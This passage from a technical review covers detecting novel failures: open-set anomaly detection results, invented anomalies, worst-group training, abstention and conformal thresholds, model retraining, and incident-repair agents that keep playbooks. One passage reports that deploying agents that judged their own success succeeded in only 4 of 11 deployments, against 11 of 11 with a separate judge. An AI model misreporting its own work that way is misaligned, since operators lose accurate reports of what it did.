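| BrainMRI | 1 | 0.970 | – | – | – |
| HeadCT | 1 | 0.972 | – | – | – |

The last four datasets each have only one type of anomaly, so their scores of 0.965 to 0.991 are for recurring anomalies alone. On unseen types, DRA scored between 0.695 and 0.945. Compared with the mixed test, its score was 0.08 lower on solar cells and about 0.15 lower on fabric and Mars images, but almost the same on carpet and Hyper-Kvasir.

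Averaged over the six groups with both tests, DRA beat DevNet by 0.05 on unseen types and by 0.025 in the mixed test, so the extra heads helped with unseen types, although DevNet was better on metal nuts. KDAD also beat DRA when the labelled defects all came from monocrystalline solar cells, scoring 0.796 on the other cell type to DRA's 0.731.

Ding and colleagues also tested a version with only the seen-anomaly head. On unseen types, the full method scored 0.046 higher than this version on fabric and 0.070 higher on solar cells. In the mixed test, the gains were only 0.012 and 0.014. On Hyper-Kvasir, by contrast, the gain was larger in the mixed test (0.059) than on unseen types (0.038).

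These AUROCs are good evidence that the method ranks unseen anomalies better, but not that it would catch many of them within a fixed alert budget.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Two later methods put more effort into describing normal images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that invented anomalies cannot cover every real pattern and inherit the biases of the data they are made from. Their method, DPDL, learns 32 bell-shaped clusters, called prototypes, and a transformation that moves the features of normal images towards them and those of labelled anomalies away. A separate loss term spreads the images' features apart so that they don't collapse into one point. DPDL still adds invented anomalies, made with CutMix, to the labelled ones.

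MPFM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, treats the prototypes as parts of one continuous distribution. This should stop it from flagging unusual but healthy products that fall between clusters. One of its four scores is

*S*_g(*z*) = −log Σₖ πₖ *N*(ψ(*z*); μₖ, *s*²*I*),

where *z* is the image's features, ψ the learned transformation, and πₖ and μₖ the weight and centre of prototype *k*. The score is high when the transformed image lies far from every prototype. Both methods assume that unseen anomalies will fall outside the normal region, even after a transformation that never encountered them in training.

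The table gives AUROC with ten labelled anomalies on the four datasets that have both a mixed score and one for unseen types.

| Dataset | DRA, mixed | DPDL, mixed | MPFM, mixed | DRA, unseen | DPDL, unseen | MPFM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITEX | 0.893 | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.733 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| ELPV | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.962 | 0.766 | 0.818 | 0.832 |
| Mastcam | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.695 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
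| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.834 | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.844 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Mean | 0.855 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.760 | 0.815 | 0.834 |

Both successors improved on unseen types in all four datasets, but they improved more in the mixed test, so the difference between the two means grew from about 0.10 for DRA to 0.14 for MPFM. An operator who looked only at the mixed scores would think the problem was nearly solved. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026), which extends the task to three-dimensional industrial data, avoids this by testing only on normal samples and unseen types.

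The figures for DRA are copied from earlier papers, which weakens the comparison. MPFM's settings, such as 32 prototypes, also scored highest in its published sensitivity tests, so the researchers may have chosen them partly based on test results.

The rule for choosing which stage of training to score can change which detector ranks first. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) trained three open-set detectors for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as accounts or products. They used identical data splits and ten random seeds. They scored each run once at the training stage that did best on the test set, and once at the stage that did best on validation data containing only known anomalies. An operator could use only the second rule. The top-ranked detector differed between the two rules on two of the seven graphs where all three detectors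 ran.

Choosing on the test set raised the AUROC of the researchers' own detector by 0.045 to 0.080 on three small graphs where the "anomalies" were rare but ordinary categories, such as a type of product. On one of these graphs, the increase was 0.178 when they counted only unseen types. On three graphs with real fraud labels, it was at most 0.014.

The audit also found that pseudo-labelling, in which a detector labels new cases it is confident about and then learns from them, helped with artificial anomalies but not with real ones. Removing it lowered AUROC by 0.038 to 0.065 on the three graphs with relabelled categories. On the three fraud graphs, removing it made no significant difference on one and raised AUROC slightly on the other two. The fraud graphs have no separate unseen types, so these results do not show whether pseudo-labelling helps detect new types of real anomaly.

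### Invented anomalies and deliberate faults

Outlier exposure trains a detector to flag examples from an unrelated dataset, in the hope that it will also flag other unfamiliar inputs. Other methods create artificial anomalies by altering normal examples or building on known anomalies. All of these methods help only if the added examples teach the detector to flag inputs like the real failures that later occur.

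Let *c* be the share of novel failures in that region. Recall on novel failures is then

*R*_nov = *c* × *R*_in + (1 − *c*) × *R*_out,

where *R*_in is recall inside the region and *R*_out recall outside it. Suppose both are 20% before the invented cases are added, and *c* is 30%. If training raises *R*_in to 90% and leaves *R*_out unchanged, recall on novel failures rises to 41%. If *R*_out also falls to 5%, because the detector has become specialised in the invented cases, recall rises only to about 31%.

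The audit describes a method that shows why coverage can be narrow. It starts from the average normal case and moves a known anomaly further out in the same direction:

new case = normal average + η × (known anomaly − normal average), with η between 1.2 and 2.

In the earlier memory-leak example, a normal window might have 50% memory use and 1% failed requests, and a leak might have 86% and 21%. With η = 1.2, the method creates a more severe leak, with about 93% memory use and 25% failed requests. It would never create a window like the crashing program's, which had lower memory use than normal.

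Ding and colleagues compared different sources of invented anomalies. The table shows DRA's AUROC on unseen types with ten labelled anomalies.

| Source of invented anomalies | Carpet | AITEX | ELPV | Hyper-Kvasir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles moved within normal images (CutMix) | 0.935 | 0.733 | 0.766 | 0.751 |
| Thin strips pasted into normal images | 0.850 | 0.611 | 0.710 | 0.824 |
| Photographs of other products | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.646 | 0.833 |
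| Glaucoma images | 0.779 | 0.633 | 0.676 | 0.844 |

On carpet, images altered by moving rectangles showed something like a real defect and worked far better than outside images. On Hyper-Kvasir, the altered images did worst. Ding and colleagues suggest that they did not resemble real lesions, while the glaucoma images had more relevant features. This is only part of the explanation, because photographs of industrial products did almost as well as the glaucoma images. It is therefore hard to predict which invented anomalies will help, and an operator has no examples of unseen failures to test them on.

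Training on random points scattered across the feature space can work without imitating any particular failure, as it did for Lau and colleagues. But covering the space densely becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Dividing two features into ten ranges each gives 100 combinations, while dividing all 82 features in Zaro's network data the same way gives 10⁸².

Engineers can also cause faults deliberately in a test copy of a service, for example by filling a disk or cutting a network connection, and record the telemetry. Unlike randomly generated points, these records follow the behaviour of the actual system. The injected fault is no longer novel to a detector trained on them. In Wang's tests with simulated defects at the Large Hadron Collider, the classifier caught more than twice as many defective blocks when it had trained on their type. When it had trained only on the other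 seven types, it did worse than a scan with no defect training. Fault injection is therefore a good way to prepare for failures that engineers can foresee, but it is much less dependable for the rest.

### Ten examples of a rare fault

Reweighting and oversampling are meant to keep a model from ignoring rare cases. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare example by *w*, and oversampling has much the same effect by including each rare example *w* times. Both rely on future rare faults resembling the recorded ones.

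Suppose the training data contain 10,000 healthy windows and ten windows with a known rare fault. A measurement *x* averages 0 in healthy windows and 3 in faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier that minimises the weighted number of errors raises an alarm when

*w* × 10 × *p*_fault(*x*) > 10,000 × *p*_healthy(*x*).

| | Alarm threshold | Recall on the known fault | False-positive rate |
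|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |
| *w* = 100 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |

Weighting raises recall on the known fault from 21% to 77%. But a fault that is absent from the training data and lowers the measurement to an average of −3 remains practically undetectable with or without weighting. It contributes nothing to the loss, even when faults are weighted 100 times as heavily. If the absent fault instead had an average of 1.5, its recall would rise from 1% to 22%, but only because the lower threshold happens to include more of it.

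In this example, lowering the threshold would have the same effect as weighting, so recall at a given false-positive rate is identical with or without weighting. In a model with many inputs, extra weight can also change which patterns the model learns, which may improve detection of known faults beyond what a lower threshold would achieve. But weighting ten records to count as 1,000 doesn't add independent examples. If all ten faults occurred on the same server, the weighted data still represents only that server's faults.

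Ding and colleagues' comparison included an ordinary classifier trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies easily. The table shows the classifier's AUROC.

| Dataset | Mixed, 1 label | Mixed, 10 labels | Unseen only, 1 label | Unseen only, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITEX | 0.538 | 0.841 | 0.624 | 0.635 |
| ELPV | 0.457 | 0.818 | 0.691 | 0.646 |
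| Mastcam | 0.542 | 0.703 | 0.524 | 0.616 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.668 | 0.773 | 0.571 | 0.786 |

On fabric and solar cells, training with nine more labelled anomalies greatly improved the mixed score but barely improved detection of unseen types, or made it worse. On Hyper-Kvasir, it improved detection of unseen types considerably, presumably because the dataset's anomaly types share visible features. The comparison does not include an unweighted loss, so it does not isolate the effect of the weighting.

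### Protecting the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, an approach that Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* as empirical risk minimisation:

min over θ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*h*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *h*_θ is the model with parameters θ. A large group can dominate this average. Worst-group training divides the examples into known groups and minimises the highest group loss instead:

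min over θ of max over *g* in *G* of *L*_g(θ),

where *L*_g is the average loss in group *g* and *G* is the set of groups in the training data. The example below uses invented losses for two models.

| | Full disk, 900 cases | Memory leak, 90 cases | Expired certificate, 10 cases | Average loss | Worst known group | Lock conflict, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.128 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
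| Model B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.162 | 0.40 | 3.00 |

Ordinary training prefers model A, and worst-group training prefers model B. Neither takes account of lock conflicts, on which B happens to be worse.

Worst-group training protects against changes in the mix of known failure types. If a later period contains the same groups in proportions λ_g, its expected loss is Σ λ_g*L*_g, which cannot exceed the highest *L*_g. In the example, B's average loss would stay at or below 0.40 even if every failure were an expired certificate, while A's could reach 2.00. This guarantee assumes that each group still looks the same and that the measured losses are accurate. It doesn't apply to a lock conflict, because the maximum didn't include that type's loss.

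Domain generalisation trains a detector on data from several environments, such as hospitals or data centres, to find patterns that hold in all of them, on the assumption that they will also hold in a new one. A detector trained this way might recognise memory exhaustion in an unfamiliar service. Memory exhaustion is a recurring cause, however, and there is less reason to expect the method to work on an entirely new one.

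The WILDS collection of datasets with real distribution shifts appeared in 2020. Models trained with existing methods for handling such shifts, including worst-group training, still performed worse on shifted data than on familiar data. Many of the shifts involved new hospitals, countries or users, so the results are only weak evidence about new failure types.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, varies the share of unseen anomaly types but does not test worst-group training. It compares 36 methods, including ordinary classifiers and specialised detectors such as DevNet. In one test on tabular data, the known anomalies differed greatly from normal data and the unseen ones only slightly. The specialised detectors led when every test anomaly was of a known type, but fell behind as the share of unseen types grew. Performance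 fell less for CatBoost, an ordinary classifier made of decision trees, and for TabPFN and LimiX, general-purpose models pretrained on other data. When the known anomalies were close to normal, the specialised detectors trailed even when every test anomaly was of a known type.

This is strong evidence that a new training method should be compared with a good general-purpose classifier as well as with other specialised detectors. But the benchmark sorted anomaly types by their distance from normal data, so it covers only particular kinds of novelty and may not reflect the order in which real failures appear.

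### Two detectors with one alert budget

A classifier for known failures and a detector trained only on normal data have different weaknesses, so an operator could run both and raise an alarm when either one does. The joint false-positive rate is

FPR_joint = FPR₁ + FPR₂ − FPR_both,

where FPR_both is the share of normal events that both flag. If each detector has a limit of 0.5%, the joint rate can't exceed 1%, however much their false alarms overlap. Running both at 1% could double the number of false alarms.

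As an invented example, suppose healthy windows score 0 on average on both detectors. The classifier's scores average 4 for recurring failures and 0.5 for novel ones, while the normal-only detector's scores average 2.5 for both. All scores have a standard deviation of 1, the two detectors' scores are independent within each group, and 5% of failures are novel.

| | False-positive rate | Recurring failures caught | Novel failures caught | All failures caught |
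|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1% | 95.3% | 3.4% | 90.7% |
| Normal-only detector alone | 1% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Both, at 0.5% each | Just under 1% | 95.9% | 48.0% | 93.5% |

Adding the second detector raises recall on novel failures by about 45 points but overall recall by only 3. An evaluation that reported only overall recall would make the second detector seem barely useful.

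The result depends on the normal-only detector being reasonably good. If it gave failures an average score of 1 instead of 2.5, the pair would catch 7.5% of novel failures and 92.7% of recurring ones. Overall recall would fall to 88.5%, below that of the classifier alone, because half the alert budget would go to a detector that found very little.

Detectors that model only normal patterns are often weak in practice. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, two such detectors kept stable scores as the share of unseen anomaly types grew, but they typically did no better than methods that used no labels. In one example on metal nuts, such a detector found both known and unseen anomalies but also raised many false alarms.

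Zaro's results allow a rough estimate of how well a combination might work in intrusion detection. If the random forest and the normal-only isolation forest had scored the same flows, counting an alarm from either would have raised average detection of withheld attack families from 76.2% to between 78% and 85%, with a false-positive rate of up to about 2%. Nearly all of the gain would have come from port scans. The gain would probably have been smaller if the combined false-positive rate had been held to 1%.

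The table compares overall scores from Yao and colleagues' benchmark, measured as the average area under the precision–recall curve on tabular data. In XGBOD, XGBoost also takes as input the scores of several detectors that learn without labels.

| Share of training anomalies with labels | XGBoost | XGBOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.241 | 0.481 |
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| 50% | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| 100% | 0.858 | 0.864 |

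The extra unsupervised scores doubled performance when labels were very scarce and made almost no difference when every training anomaly was labeled. This is good evidence that combining labels with unsupervised scores can make up for missing labels. It does not show how well XGBOD detects types of failure that are absent from its training data. XGBoost could learn to ignore an unsupervised score that is useful only for those failures. Separate alarms avoid this risk because each detector can raise an alarm on its own.

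## Can a system recognise a novel case, hand it over and learn from it?

A system can refer some novel cases to people and learn from them afterwards. However, novelty checks miss many novel cases, and learning helps mainly when a failure recurs. In a 2026 test, an agent that stored its past repairs resolved repeated faults about twice as fast as one without memory. The two agents had the same success rate on new faults.

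### Referring 20 of 100 incidents

Abstention means declining to answer automatically and passing the case to a person or another system. It requires a novelty score, which is higher for cases less similar to earlier ones, and a threshold above which the system refers a case. It also requires a way to reach someone who can act, such as the on-call engineer for the affected service.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 incidents are novel. The novelty check catches 12 of them but also refers 8 recurring ones.

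| | Referred to engineers | Answered automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Recurring | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Engineers receive 20 of the 100 incidents, and the system answers the other 80, of which 8 are still novel. If the system is right about 90% of recurring incidents and 20% of novel ones, it answers 83% of those 80 correctly, compared with 76% if it answered all 100.

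Whether 83% is enough depends on the cost of mistakes. Let *h* be the time an engineer needs to handle an incident without help, *v* the time to check an automatic answer, and *w* the extra time that a wrong answer wastes. Automation saves time only if its accuracy *a* satisfies

*a* > (*v* + *w*) / (*h* + *w*).

With *h* = 60, *v* = 10 and *w* = 40 minutes, the required accuracy is 50%. If a wrong repair makes the outage worse and *w* is 440 minutes, the required accuracy rises to 90%.

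| Total engineer time | All automatic | With the novelty check | All handled by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer wastes 40 minutes | 3,400 minutes | 3,360 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| A wrong answer wastes 440 minutes | 13,000 minutes | 8,800 minutes | 6,000 minutes |

The check saves almost no time when mistakes waste little of it, because engineers now have to handle eight recurring incidents that the system would mostly have got right. It saves a lot of time when mistakes waste a lot, but engineers would then do better to handle every incident themselves. To reach 90% accuracy while the check still misses eight novel cases, the system would have to be correct on 98% of the recurring incidents it answers.

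### High confidence in a wrong answer

The simplest novelty score is the model's own lack of confidence. But classifiers are typically most confident far from the boundary between known classes, which is where a new failure may lie. Suppose the classifier in the earlier memory-leak example, with its threshold at 70% memory use, calculates the probability that a window is healthy as

*p*(healthy) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(*m* − 70))),

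where *m* is memory use in percent. A typical healthy window, at 50%, gets a probability of 98.2%. The crashing program, at 15%, gets 99.998%, so no rule that refers low-confidence cases would pick it out.

Classifiers that choose among several causes have a similar problem, because their probabilities for the known causes usually have to add up to 1. Evidence against one cause then raises the probability of the others, even if all of them are wrong.

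Distance from the training data would work better here, because the crashing program uses far less memory than in any healthy window. However, a software update can also move healthy behaviour away from the training data, and a new cause with familiar symptoms may produce data close to it.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold in a way that limits unnecessary referrals. The operator first collects novelty scores for *n* familiar cases that the model did not train on, called calibration cases. A new case with score *s* then gets the value

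*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above *s*) / (*n* + 1).

If familiar cases keep coming from the same distribution as the calibration cases, at most 5% of them will have a *p* of 0.05 or less. With 99 calibration cases, the system would refer a new case if at most four of them scored as high or higher.

This guarantee covers only familiar cases, so it doesn't ensure the system catches any particular share of novel ones. It also fails when the distribution shifts. For example, if the scores of familiar cases follow a normal distribution and an update raises them by one standard deviation, the system refers about 26% of familiar cases instead of 5%.

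Recalibrating on recent cases restores the limit, provided those cases really are familiar. If five of the 99 calibration cases were unrecognised failures, the system would not refer any later case that scored lower than all five.

Other conformal methods return a set of possible causes that contains the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. If one incident in ten is novel, a method could reach 90% by including the correct cause for every recurring incident and for no novel one.

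### How often do systems hold back?

Tests of abstention on real incidents are scarce, and Roy and colleagues did not record whether the cases their agent declined were novel.

In *Incident Memory*, Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026) tested a system of that name on a public log of 24,918 real support incidents. The system gives each incident a "fingerprint" based on the metric that triggered the alert, the direction and size of the anomaly, and the time of the week. It then looks up a playbook, a sequence of steps that often occurred in resolved incidents with the same fingerprint. If it finds none, it gives no guidance.

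The system had a playbook for all but 0.3% of the 6,934 test incidents. In 15.7% of incidents, however, the steps engineers took did not even partially match a playbook. The system would therefore have offered a poorly matching playbook in about 15% of incidents, or more than 1,000. Agrawal and Suresh Babu attribute roughly half of the 15.7% to fingerprints too rare to have a playbook, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.3% of incidents lacking one.

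*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent, SDO, on deliberately injected faults. After each successful repair, SDO writes a playbook and a detector script, a short program that checks for signs of the fault and suggests the playbook. If no script suggests a playbook, the incident may be new.

The researchers compared these scripts with two other ways of searching the same playbooks, using 30 incidents with causes the agent had already handled and 30 with new causes.

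| Search method | Relevant playbooks found | Suggestions that were relevant | New-cause incidents that got a suggestion | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 40% | 8% | 100% | 64 seconds |
| Language model | 77% | 53% | 17% | 483 seconds |
| Detector scripts | 73% | 48% | 30% | 11 seconds |

The similarity search always returned its five closest matches, so it never flagged an incident as new. The scripts correctly suggested nothing for 21 of the 30 incidents with new causes. The language model did so for 25, but it took about 45 times as long. Li and colleagues do not report how many repeated incidents got no suggestion, so the rate of unnecessary referrals is unknown.

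### Learning after the first occurrence

Suppose a new type of failure occurs on days 0, 3, 8, 15 and 40, and a detector catches 20% of novel failures and 90% of recurring ones. If engineers retrain it on day 30, the first four failures are novel to it, and it catches an average of 1.7 of the five. If they instead retrain it on the first failure the next day, the average rises to 3.8.

Expected recall would increase from 34% to 76%, but the detector would still catch only 20% of failures on first encounter. Faster updates shorten the time a failure type remains novel. Evaluators have to score first occurrences separately to find out whether a system also handles novel cases better.

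The example also assumes that engineers find out about the first failure even if the detector misses it. Otherwise there may be no labelled case to learn from.

### When should engineers update a model?

Lyu and colleagues compared strategies for updating models that predict job failures at Google and Alibaba and disk errors at Backblaze. Periodic retraining builds a new model after every period. Drift-triggered retraining does so only when there are signs that the data have changed, such as a rise in the model's error rate. A time-based ensemble combines models from different periods, and online learning adjusts a model as new cases arrive. The table shows AUROC for random forests, with the number of retrainings and total training time for Backblaze.

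| Strategy | Google | Alibaba | Backblaze | Retrainings | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Periodic retraining | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 17 | 102 minutes |
| Drift-triggered retraining (DDM) | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 3 | 35 minutes |
| Time-based ensemble (AWE) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 17 | 98 minutes |
| Online learning (ARF) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Continuous | 81 minutes |

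Retraining models only when drift was detected matched periodic retraining on two datasets and took about a third of the training time or less. Online learning did well only on the Backblaze data. The researchers suspect this is because the failure rate changed gradually in that dataset, while it fluctuated quickly in the Google and Alibaba data. The best online method on the Backblaze data had an AUROC of 0.91 but took about 17.5 hours to score the test data, compared with about 4 minutes for the periodically retrained random forest.

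A rise in the error rate is a poor signal of a rare new failure. One of the drift tests in the study, STEPD, compares the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in an older and a newer period with *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases:

*Z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p* is the overall error rate. Suppose each period has 100,000 cases and the error rate is normally 1%. If the model misses ten failures of a new type, the rate rises to 1.01% and *Z* is only about 0.2. It would take about 90 extra errors to reach the usual threshold of 1.96. The test also needs correct labels, which may arrive long after the failures.

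Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used a drift detector that needs no labels because it monitors properties of the data such as variance. They tested it with an autoencoder on 67 series of Yahoo web traffic. The autoencoder's F1 was 0.37 without updates, 0.41 with drift-triggered retraining and 0.46 with weekly retraining, using a sliding window of recent data. Recall was 49%, 55% and 59% respectively, so drift-triggered retraining missed some anomalies that weekly retraining caught. On 17 series of server measurements, drift-triggered retraining did almost as well as daily retraining, with an F1 of 0.36 compared with 0.37.

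Retraining can also make a detector worse. SR, a simpler method, dropped from an F1 of 0.25 to 0.19 on the Yahoo data when weekly updates discarded older records.

Engineers can also keep old models and choose among them. In *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, Lyu and colleagues found that selection methods that consider closeness in time tended to do better and could outperform periodic retraining, but still fell short of the best possible choice of model. An old model may be useful when earlier conditions return, but it can't have been trained on a failure type that has never occurred before.

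### Updating without labels

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OMLog*, present a log anomaly detector that updates itself without labelled failures. It processes logs in batches:

1. It checks whether the batch contains new types of log event. If not, it measures how much the batch differs from earlier data.
2. If there are no new events and the difference is small, the existing model scores the batch.
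3. Otherwise, a separate autoencoder picks out sequences that look normal based on each message's time, component and severity level.
4. The detector trains on the apparently normal sequences closest in time to those it has to score, and then scores them.

The measure of difference in the first step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For earlier sequences *P* and new sequences *Q*,

MMD² = mean *k*(*P*, *P*) − 2 × mean *k*(*P*, *Q*) + mean *k*(*Q*, *Q*),

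where *k*(*u*, *v*) = e^(−‖*u* − *v*‖²/σ) is close to 1 for similar sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel out.

The table shows results on the BGL supercomputer logs, with half of the data used for training.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time to score the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMLog without updates | 18.1% | 79.4% | 0.296 | – |
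| LogOnline, updated with every batch | 44.3% | 78.2% | 0.565 | 234 seconds |
| OMLog | 56.3% | 76.4% | 0.648 | 158 seconds |

Updating tripled precision but slightly lowered recall, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. On the more stable HDFS logs, OMLog had an F1 of 0.937 and LogOnline had 0.900. These scores are probably optimistic, because Tian and colleagues tested at several stages of training and kept the best results. They did not measure recall separately for new types of failure.

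### When a slow failure becomes normal

A detector that updates automatically can come to treat a failure as normal. Suppose a memory leak increases a server's memory use from 50% by half a percentage point a day, and a detector raises an alarm when use is 10 points above the average it has learned. Without updates, it would raise an alarm after about 20 days. If it retrains every day on the previous seven days, the learned average stays only 2 points below current use, and the server runs out of memory after 100 days without an alarm.

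OMLog's filter might not prevent this. If the leaking program keeps writing routine messages from the usual component at the usual severity level, the autoencoder could classify them as normal. Tian and colleagues did not test such a case. With 80% of the BGL data used for training, updating the detector lowered recall from 99.1% to 77.2%. It may have learned to treat some failures as normal, but the version without updates had a precision of 15.8%, so its high recall may have come from flagging most sequences.

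Yu and colleagues had engineers label the new data for cloud systems, which reduces the risk but takes time. A safeguard that takes less work is to keep an older model running and investigate when it disagrees with the updated one. In SDO, a separate agent writes health checks from an operator's definition of a healthy application, and the agent making repairs cannot change them. When Li and colleagues had agents deploy 11 applications, all 11 deployments worked with a separate judge, but only 4 worked when the deploying agent judged its own success.

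### Does a memory of past repairs help with new faults?

SDO's playbooks use placeholders instead of service names, so after repairing a service that referred to a missing configuration file, for example, SDO can apply the same playbook to another service with that problem. The detector scripts run without a language model, so monitoring uses no tokens (the units of text that determine a language model's cost) until an incident occurs.

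Li and colleagues ran SDO and three other agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same sequence of 200 incidents in four applications. Two of the other agents stored records of past incidents instead of playbooks.

| Agent | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Similarity search of past incidents | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
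| Language model chooses past incidents | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| SDO | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

SDO's lead over the agent without memory is about five incidents, which could be due to chance. As its memory grew, SDO came to use less time and fewer tokens than the other agents.

The agent that chose which past incidents to consult solved half as many cases as the agent without memory. Once an early match looked relevant, the first agent tended to keep pursuing that explanation even when later evidence supported a different one. This is better evidence that past incidents can anchor a diagnosis than the four cases in Roy and colleagues' study. It does not show whether the effect was stronger for new causes, and that agent's long, repetitive searches may also have contributed to its poor result.

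The researchers built SDO's memory from 50 incidents and then froze it to test whether the benefits carried over to new faults. The table compares how SDO and the agent without memory performed on 30 incidents with repeated causes and 30 with new causes.

| | Repeated causes, no memory | Repeated causes, SDO | New causes, no memory | New causes, SDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
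| Median time | 584 seconds | 282 seconds | – | Similar to no memory |
| Median tokens | 5.4 million | 2.2 million | – | 17.7% more than no memory |

Memory made repeated incidents faster and cheaper to resolve, but it did not help the agent solve more of them. It had no measurable benefit for incidents with new causes. Li and colleagues report that the agent received irrelevant playbooks for nine of these incidents and rejected them without being misled, but a test of 30 incidents could easily fail to detect moderate harm. The faults were simulated, so the time savings may differ in production.

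The evidence for Incident Memory is weaker. Its playbooks fully matched 75.1% of the test incidents and partially matched another 9.2%, but these were mostly incidents with known fingerprints. Agrawal and Suresh Babu do not say whether the training incidents all came before the test incidents. The data contain only nine types of action, such as reassigning a ticket or changing its status, so a match shows that engineers processed two tickets similarly, not that the same repair would have worked.

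In 500 artificial investigations, resolution took an average of 39.1 minutes without a playbook and 16.7 minutes with one. In a smaller comparison on the artificial data, 98.5% of steps were in the right order in Incident Memory's playbooks, against 66.1% in those written by Claude Haiku, a small language model. But Claude received only ten examples per fingerprint, while Incident Memory used all of them. Agrawal and Suresh Babu did not measure the share of incidents solved or the time saved in real operations, and they expect more capable agents to close part of the gap on novel incidents.

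### Outdated playbooks

A playbook can become harmful when the system changes. If engineers follow an old instruction to restart a server that now holds the only copy of a database, they could turn a slow service into an outage.

Incident Memory halves the weight of stored facts after five years if they describe a system's structure, but after seven days if they are notes on a particular incident. Playbooks do not expire in the same way. The only sign that a playbook is outdated is that its steps become less common in new incidents. If engineers keep following an outdated playbook, its steps will stay common and the system may keep recommending it.

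SDO marks a playbook for review when a change to the application's code removes or renames something the playbook refers to. It also tells the agent to confirm that the playbook's conditions hold before acting. It does not delete playbooks just because they are rarely used, since a written record may be most valuable for a fault that occurs once a year. However, a change in an outside service might not appear in the application's code, and Li and colleagues did not test how the agent handles outdated playbooks.
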